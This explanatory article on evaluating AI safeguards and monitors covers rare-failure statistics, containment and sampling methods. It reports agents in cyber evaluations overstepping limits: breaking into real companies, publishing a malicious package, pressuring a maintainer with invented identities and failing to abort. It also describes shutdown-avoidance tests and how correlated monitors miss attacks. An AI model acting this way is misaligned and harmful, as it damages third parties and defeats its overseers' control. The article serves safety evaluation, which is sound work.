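# Evaluating AI control measures when the safeguards cannot be switched off

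## What must be estimated, and why the safeguard cannot simply be removed

A control measure, or safeguard, is anything a developer or operator places around an AI model to prevent or limit harm from it. Common examples are filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on the tools, data and networks it can reach, human review of its work, and monitors, which are systems (usually other AI models) that read an AI's inputs, reasoning or actions and flag the suspicious ones. The harm may start with a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or with the model itself, when it works as an agent, planning and acting over many steps, and does something nobody asked for. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, changes the model and so falls outside this definition, though developers usually rely on both together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert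 review of the evidence on AI risks, describes such layered systems as increasingly common. It adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that some safeguards have much less real-world evidence behind them than others.

Safeguards can work by detecting, blocking or deterring. A monitor that reads yesterday's logs only detects, and prevents nothing until a person or program acts on its alert. A filter that withholds an answer blocks, as does a network rule that keeps an agent off the public internet. Deterrence affects the decision to try at all, and account bans are the clearest example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might measure the effect of bans. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.) The test uses a red team, which is a group of people or AI systems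 authorized to attack a safeguard to measure how well it holds. Red-team members keep their accounts during the main test, but they are told when they would have been banned, and each ban adds a penalty to a score that measures time spent evading safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker loses to a ban.

### The effect of a safeguard

The causal effect of a safeguard is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it:

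effect = E[H₀] − E[H₁]

H₁ is the harm that a deployment produces over some period with the safeguard on. H₀ is the harm that the same deployment, with the same model and users over the same period, would have produced with the safeguard off. E stands for the expectation, the average over all the ways the period could have gone. A deployment runs either with the safeguard or without it, so one of the two quantities is always hypothetical. When the safeguard is in use, that quantity is H₀, the unsafe counterfactual.

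When the harm is rare, the operator learns little even from the outcome they can observe. They see a single draw of H₁, which is nearly always zero, and a yearly risk of one in ten would usually produce the same zero as one in ten thousand.

Evaluators must also specify what "without it" means, because safeguards are layered, and removing one filter is a different comparison from removing every safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied AI assistants for biology that could serve medicine or weapons. Two set-ups with an added controller passed its test of selectivity, meaning that they stopped hazardous requests more often than matched harmless ones. When the researchers broke down the result, the model provider's own blocking accounted for +55.3 points and the two added controllers for −4.3 and 0.0. Comparing the full set-up with an unprotected model would therefore have credited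 the controllers with protection that came from the provider's blocking.

### Tests without safeguards

The direct way to measure H₀ is to switch the safeguard off and count what goes wrong. In a public deployment with catastrophic stakes, that means accepting a catastrophe as part of the measurement. Evaluators do remove safeguards in tests, because a filter hides the ability they want to measure. They want to see how the pre-mitigation model behaves, meaning the model before anyone applies safeguards. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that several of these tests had reached the outside world.

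That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It left internet access on to give the agents what a capable human attacker has. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the count overstates the number of independent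 failures. AISI also warns that its own settings partly enabled the behaviour.

Anthropic's cases did cause damage. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and a later Anthropic assessment added a fourth. In all four, a Claude model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

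- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.
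- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Estimating how much of this damage the missing safeguards caused is also a counterfactual question. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the first three incidents and found that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. So two protections were absent at once, and either might have been enough. Either way, as Anthropic put it in July, running without safeguards is safe only with proper containment, and here the people in charge were wrong about the containment. AISI made a different error. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement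 quickly enough as capabilities grew.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes nested containment. Evaluators relax selected safeguards inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while controls on an outer boundary stay in force and a run stops if it threatens that boundary. The outer boundary must hold because a shutdown may not undo effects on other people's systems. Containment makes such tests tolerable but the estimate less reliable, because the sandbox has no real customers or victims and the model may have detected this. The test can show what the pre-mitigation model is able to do, but the unsafe counterfactual also depends on how often people would try to misuse the model and how the outside world would respond.

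### The chain from attempt to harm

With the whole quantity out of reach, an evaluator can break it into links and measure those that permit safe measurement. A catastrophe begins with a harmful attempt, by a person or by the AI. The safeguards then either miss the attempt, or see it and fail to stop it in time, and the attempt goes on to cause harm. Let λ be the expected number of attempts in a period, s the chance that the safeguards see an attempt, t the chance that they stop it in time once they have seen it, and h the average harm from an attempt that nothing stops. Deterrence can change the number of attempts, so λ needs one value without the safeguard (λ₀) and another with it (λ₁):

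E[H₀] = λ₀h

E[H₁] = λ₁(1 − st)h

effect = (λ₀ − λ₁)h + λ₁sth

In the last line, (λ₀ − λ₁)h is the harm from attempts that the safeguard deters, and λ₁sth is the harm from attempts that it stops. The detection and response rates multiply, so a safeguard that detects 90% of attempts and stops 90% of those it detects still lets 19% through. The formula also slightly overstates the safeguard's benefit by treating all attempts as alike. The attempts that a monitor misses probably come more often from capable attackers, who would do more damage.

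Seeing and stopping an attack are the easiest steps to measure safely, because a developer can replay a recorded attack through a monitor. Anthropic did this with its first three incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that guard its autonomous coding product would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Three incidents are a very small test set, and Anthropic built the live monitors after learning of them, so hindsight explains some of those monitors' success.

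Even a good monitor also cannot catch harmful events in activity it does not check. Evaluators therefore separate coverage, the share of an AI's activity that a monitor checks, from recall, the share of harmful events that it catches. Before the incidents, coverage was the weak spot. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

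Logs and drills can show whether a response comes in time. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July but went unnoticed for three days, until a general security alert picked up odd network traffic on the morning of the 28th. Staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert. Even a one-hour delay can matter, since 15 systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package in the roughly one hour it was public.

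The frequency of attempts is much harder to estimate. Simulations can partly show how often a model would attempt harm on its own. In a replica of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. The figures also cover only one scenario and don't show how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. There is no comparable experiment for human attackers, because nobody can simulate how many people would attempt an attack if a filter were removed.

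The remaining quantity is h, the harm from an attempt that nothing stops. No one can observe it without letting an attempt run, so the evidence comes mostly from near misses. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Three readings of a quiet record

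Most deployments produce a log with no catastrophe in it, and there are three possible explanations for such a log. The safeguard may be working, with st close to 1. Nobody may have tried anything serious, in which case a useless safeguard would have produced the same log. Or attempts may have succeeded without anyone noticing, in which case the log is wrong. Deterrence makes the log even harder to interpret, because a safeguard that deters every attempt produces the same log as one that nobody would have challenged anyway.

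Failures can go unseen for months, as they did in Anthropic's evaluations. The company began its review on 23 July 2026 and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic, the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected the activity either. The review covered about 141,000 runs, using an AI agent to search for those with possible internet access, but the search missed a set of transcripts that had it. A fourth incident, from January, was in that set and was not found until August.

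Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude read those more closely. It found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This is far better evidence than the original absence of reports, but it still depends on whether the first pass flagged the right transcripts and on a Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models had done.

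### What a good safeguard score proves

Red-team tests and benchmarks avoid one problem with the quiet record, because the testers make the attempts themselves and know how many there were. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that one successful attack in such a test proves that danger remains, but a good safeguard score does not prove that the system is safer. In the chain, a single success shows that st is below 1 for at least one kind of attempt. A long run of failed attacks covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, and on its own it does not show how the same system would perform without the safeguard.

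Other work from 2026 supports the second half of the argument. The usual score is the attack success rate, the fraction of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models can both refuse a request, and so get the same score, while assigning very different probabilities to harmful answers they could have given instead. In one example, the single answer that a standard test would have recorded showed no sign of danger, but among the alternatives searched, the harmful ones had a total probability of 0.28. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge fixed and changed only what text the defence could read during scoring. The defence's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions with one choice of text and in none with another. Uluırmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*,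 treat this as a general fault of AI evaluation, in which reported safety metrics can improve while the property they are meant to measure does not.

The first half of the argument is sound but of limited use for estimation. Few people suppose that the remaining danger is zero, and *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* even derives a lower bound on the help that attackers can still get from a useful model when the evidence about a user's purpose is easy to copy. An operator needs to know how large the danger is with and without the safeguard, and a single break-in provides almost no information about that.

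Good test scores carry much more weight when the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it, because defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) requires such an attacker for every number it reports, with one disclosed exception, a defence for which this would have taken too many resources. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, which also requires a thorough understanding of how the system works inside.

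A score also describes only the system that was tested, which may differ from the one in use because developers keep changing prompts, filters and model versions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies). None published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system that users reach.

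## What a record without catastrophes can prove

A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose that every test fails with the same probability p and that no test affects another. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

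n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to check any report of a zero complication rate when the sample is larger than 30.

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 3,000 times a day at that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, though sampling methods that make rare failures more frequent can reduce that number. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

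When the record is used to evaluate a safeguard, n also has to count attempts at harm rather than all tasks. Suppose a deployment handles 30 million tasks in a month without a catastrophe, and one task in 100,000 is a serious attempt at harm. The record bounds the rate of catastrophe per task at 1 in 10 million. But the safeguard faced only 300 attempts, so the chance that an attempt gets through could still be as high as 1%. If attempts become a hundred times more common, the bound per task no longer applies.

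Multiplying bounds can cause the opposite error, overstating the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule's pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. If an evaluator bounded the probability of each step from attempt to harm at 95% confidence and multiplied the bounds, the result would be much more pessimistic than 95% implies.

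### A trial with an unprotected arm

The rule of three concerns one system, whereas the effect of a safeguard is a difference between two. Suppose that a regulator permitted a randomised trial in which half of all tasks ran without the safeguard. Suppose also that the true catastrophe rate is 1 in a million without it (p₀) and 1 in 10 million with it (p₁). The usual formula for the number of tasks in each arm is:

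n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 10.6 million

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 10.6 million tasks in each arm, the unprotected arm should have about 11 catastrophes and the protected arm about one.

The formula treats the counts as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when only one event is expected in one arm. An exact test avoids the approximation. If the safeguard does nothing and the arms are the same size, each catastrophe is equally likely to fall in either arm. The probability of a five-to-none split in either direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level, while a six-to-none split has a probability of 3.1% and is significant. With the exact test, 10.6 million tasks per arm give 79% power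 and about 10.9 million give 80%, so the rough formula is close here.

The coin-toss calculation also shows that a trial with equal arms cannot reach significance with fewer than six catastrophes, however many tasks it runs. Its statistical power depends on the number of failures. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take only about 10,600 tasks per arm, but the unprotected arm would again have about 11 failures on average. Weaker safeguards require larger trials with more catastrophes. If the safeguard only halved a rate of 1 in a million, each arm would need about 47 million tasks, and the trial would produce about 70 catastrophes on average across both arms.

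### The limits that software engineers found

Engineers met the same arithmetic decades ago in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, began from requirements such as the one for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. They asked what an observer should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no real opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance that the program survives another t hours:

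R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand, and roughly one chance in a thousand of another million. Before expecting a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure, this observer would have to watch 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

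AI developers can gather evidence faster than the aircraft industry could, because they can run a million copies of a model at once and a large service collects millions of tasks in days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) saw the start of this change in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. In AI testing the oracle is often another model. If it misses one failure in ten, 3 million tests that it passed as clean do not quite support a bound of one in a million. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

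The 1993 paper also described two ways regulators had dealt with the problem. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice, which the two researchers considered insufficient. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. I think the nuclear approach suits AI safeguards better only where the extra mechanisms really are separate.

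### What driverless cars have shown

Self-driving cars are the best-known public example of these limits. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers in the United States, who had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The smallest figure, from the rule of three, is 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

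Ten years later, the largest fleet has nearly reached the first of those distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 95% figure compares about three serious crashes with the 58 expected at the human rate. If the human rate is treated as known, an exact calculation on three events still gives a reduction of at least about 85%.

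The result has been fairly stable as mileage has grown. A 2025 Waymo analysis covering 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and a later update covering 170 million miles found 92% fewer serious-injury crashes.

These results are consistent with the RAND arithmetic, because serious-injury crashes are much more common than deaths and the improvement was much larger than the 20% in the RAND example. Waymo states that it still has too few miles for a significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had just under three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of the threshold set by the rule of three.

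The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo does the analysis itself, though from public crash reports that others can check. Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects for this when counting all injuries but not when counting serious ones, so the human record on serious injuries probably looks better than it was. The figures exclude freeways. They also pool all software versions, because splitting them would reduce statistical power, so they measure the fleet's past average and can't be used to certify the next release. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment for that.

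The result was possible because there was a benchmark. Human drivers supply the comparison arm every day, and society already tolerates and counts their crashes. If the unprotected failure rate were known to be 1 in a million, an evaluator could drop the unprotected arm and run 3 million protected tasks. A safeguard that made the system ten times safer would have a 74% chance of completing them without a failure. AI safeguards have no such benchmark for catastrophic harm, because nobody runs the same deployments unprotected and records what happens.

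### Starting from prior evidence

Evaluators always know something about how a safeguard works before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge as a prior probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the test results then update. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that informative priors are especially valuable when no failures have been observed, partly because different priors meant to express ignorance give conflicting answers.

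When there have been no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, an observer who could just about justify that conclusion had already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

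Choosing a complete prior also forces an evaluator to state beliefs they don't have. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference in which the evaluator states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot plausibly go. The method searches all the priors that fit those statements for the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim, and reports that confidence.

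When no test has failed, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the favourable probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed bound p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean tests, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is no higher than p is:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take a claimed bound of 1 in a million and an engineering goal of 1 in 10 million. Solving for n at 95% confidence gives:

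| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

A prior confidence of 90% cuts the testing to little more than a quarter of what the rule of three requires, while a prior of 50% does not reduce it. The two 95% figures also mean different things, since the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about the failure rate and the rule of three's figure describes how often a bad system would pass.

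A single failure can undo this reduction in testing. Suppose the evaluator starts at 90% confidence, runs the 0.8 million tests and sees one failure. With a floor on the failure rate of 1 in a billion, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 2%. This is the worst case over all the permitted priors, not a sensible best estimate, but it shows how little the evaluator had specified about the prior.

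A prior of 90% could come from past successes. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts out ignorant, and then sees a development method succeed n times out of n, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But success here means that the product met its extreme reliability target, which developers have rarely confirmed for any product, so eight earlier AI models without a known disaster would not count as eight successes.

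Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of confidence is simple safety equipment that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. Among AI safeguards, a network rule that blocks all outside connections resembles such equipment more than a monitor built on a language model does. Engineers still need to check that the equipment is installed as designed, as the misconfigured test environments of 2026 showed.

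One of the method's developers wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a fair objection to always assuming the worst: conservative bounds can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. Suppose an operator must choose between an old filter with 10,000 clean tests and a new one with 1,000. The rule of three gives the old filter a failure-rate bound ten times lower than the new one's, even if everything else known about the two designs favours the new one.

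Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that coarse logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to use them conservatively. They studied a car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their worked example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record these only as four failures, although a missed danger matters far more than a false alarm.

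In their example, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. An analyst has to do the same for every request that an AI filter blocks. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these reconstructions are correct.

### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate and trials that do not affect one another. Zhao and colleagues defend these assumptions as an acceptable approximation for many practical cases of driving, but the assumptions are much harder to defend for AI safeguards.

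The most common problem is that the system changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that strong prior confidence can make testing feasible, but requires the same version of the software throughout. Read strictly, this means a developer who updates a model every month would start again from zero each time. That is probably too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Salako and Muhammad cite recent extensions of the conservative method that carry some confidence over from one version to the next, but these rely on an assumption about the change, such as that it made the system no less safe.

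Experience with ordinary software suggests caution about that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make things. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a model changes far more than a typical software fix does.

When tasks share causes of failure, there are fewer independent trials than tasks. A million tasks might consist of 1,000 templates, each run 1,000 times with trivial changes. If the outcome depends only on the template, the evaluator has 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examined the conservative method when trials are not fully independent and found that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number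 spread out. The unsanctioned actions AISI recorded were clustered in this way.

Layered safeguards depend even more on independence. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, whose outputs go to a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

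Testing can rarely settle which case applies. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would most likely show none, even though the system would be about 1,000 times less reliable than the calculation implied.

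Experiments on less reliable software, where joint failures are frequent enough to count, provided evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same should apply to monitors. Two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but up to 1 in 100 if the same attacks fool both. For monitors built on similar models or trained on similar data, the joint miss rate is probably well above 1 in 10,000.

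The arithmetic is least reliable against adaptive adversaries, because they choose the inputs. A test record predicts future performance only if the test inputs resemble those the system will later face. Suppose one ordinary request in a billion triggers a flaw in a filter. Three million tests drawn from ordinary traffic would have a 99.7% chance of finding no failures, and the bound of one in a million would be correct for that traffic. But an attacker who finds the trigger can send it every time, which means a failure rate of 100% for that attacker. The tests provide no evidence about how long it would take to find the trigger.

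## Estimating rare model failures by sampling

A language model samples each word from a probability distribution. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* pointed out that a model can therefore pass a test despite having a sizeable chance of giving a harmful answer. Developers learn more from each prompt by measuring that chance, and they can do so on an isolated machine where harmful answers reach nobody.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had received safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at every step, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

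### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query draws a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. Their method starts by measuring p for a few hundred test queries. The evaluator either samples many answers to each query or reads off the probability that the model assigns to one fixed harmful sentence. Each p then becomes a score:

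ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest score marks roughly the level that one query in 100 exceeds, and the highest marks the level for one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

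log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. The riskiest of n future queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so the forecast comes from setting S equal to 1/n:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The straight line is an assumption with some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values in a large sample usually follow one of three patterns, and in one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a straight line.

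On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 reaches p = 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast assumes that it keeps shrinking at that rate:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
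| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the evaluator had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have given a bound that did not show this trend.

Small probabilities also add up across queries. If n queries each get one answer, and query i has probability pᵢ of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, this is 63%.

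Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases overall. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal curve to all the scores and not just the highest, underestimated it in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

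Across all the combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, but the mean error was 1.7 orders, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny because each was the chance of the model producing one exact sentence, and that probably made the errors larger. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a telltale keyword, and the mean error was 0.17 orders.

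The method also worked on behaviour that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and forecast how likely the model was to choose that option under the worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

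None of these deployments was more than a thousand times larger than the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate across six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast across that large a range.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

Extrapolation forecasts failures that nobody has seen. Importance sampling instead makes the failures common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator builds a deliberately unsafe version of the model, samples N answers from it and computes:

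estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not. P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the answer's weight.

Suppose the original model answers some request harmfully once in 100,000 times, and its harmful answers are of two kinds: A, with a probability of 9 in a million, and B, with a probability of 1 in a million. The unsafe version gives A 45% of the time and B 5% of the time. Every harmful answer then has the same weight, 0.00002. Out of 1,000 samples, about 500 are harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need around 100 million answers to be as precise.

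A badly chosen unsafe version makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose it gives B half the time and A only once in 10,000. The weights are now 0.000002 for B and 0.09 for A. About nine times in ten, the 1,000 samples contain no A, and the estimate is 1 in a million, ten times too low. In most of the remaining runs, a single A appears and makes the estimate about nine times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any of them are close to the true value. The low runs also look reliable, because their roughly 500 harmful answers all have the same weight.

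Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and acknowledge that an evaluator cannot prove from the observed weights that no important path is missing. Longer answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is a product over all its words. A 1% mismatch per word, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 20,000 over 1,000 words.

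Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by shifting the model's internal activations, then searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. On the five models, the estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, in tests on two of the models with 20 questions per trait.

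The brute-force reference used 10,000 answers per request, so at a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it would contain only about ten failures. Some published estimates go as low as 10⁻¹², which the reference cannot check.

Yang and colleagues did more to verify their method. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events, as rare as 10⁻⁹, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. The method retrains the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For the simplest events, where particular tokens appear in the output, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about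 16. These estimates are rough, but plain sampling with the same number of samples would have returned zero.

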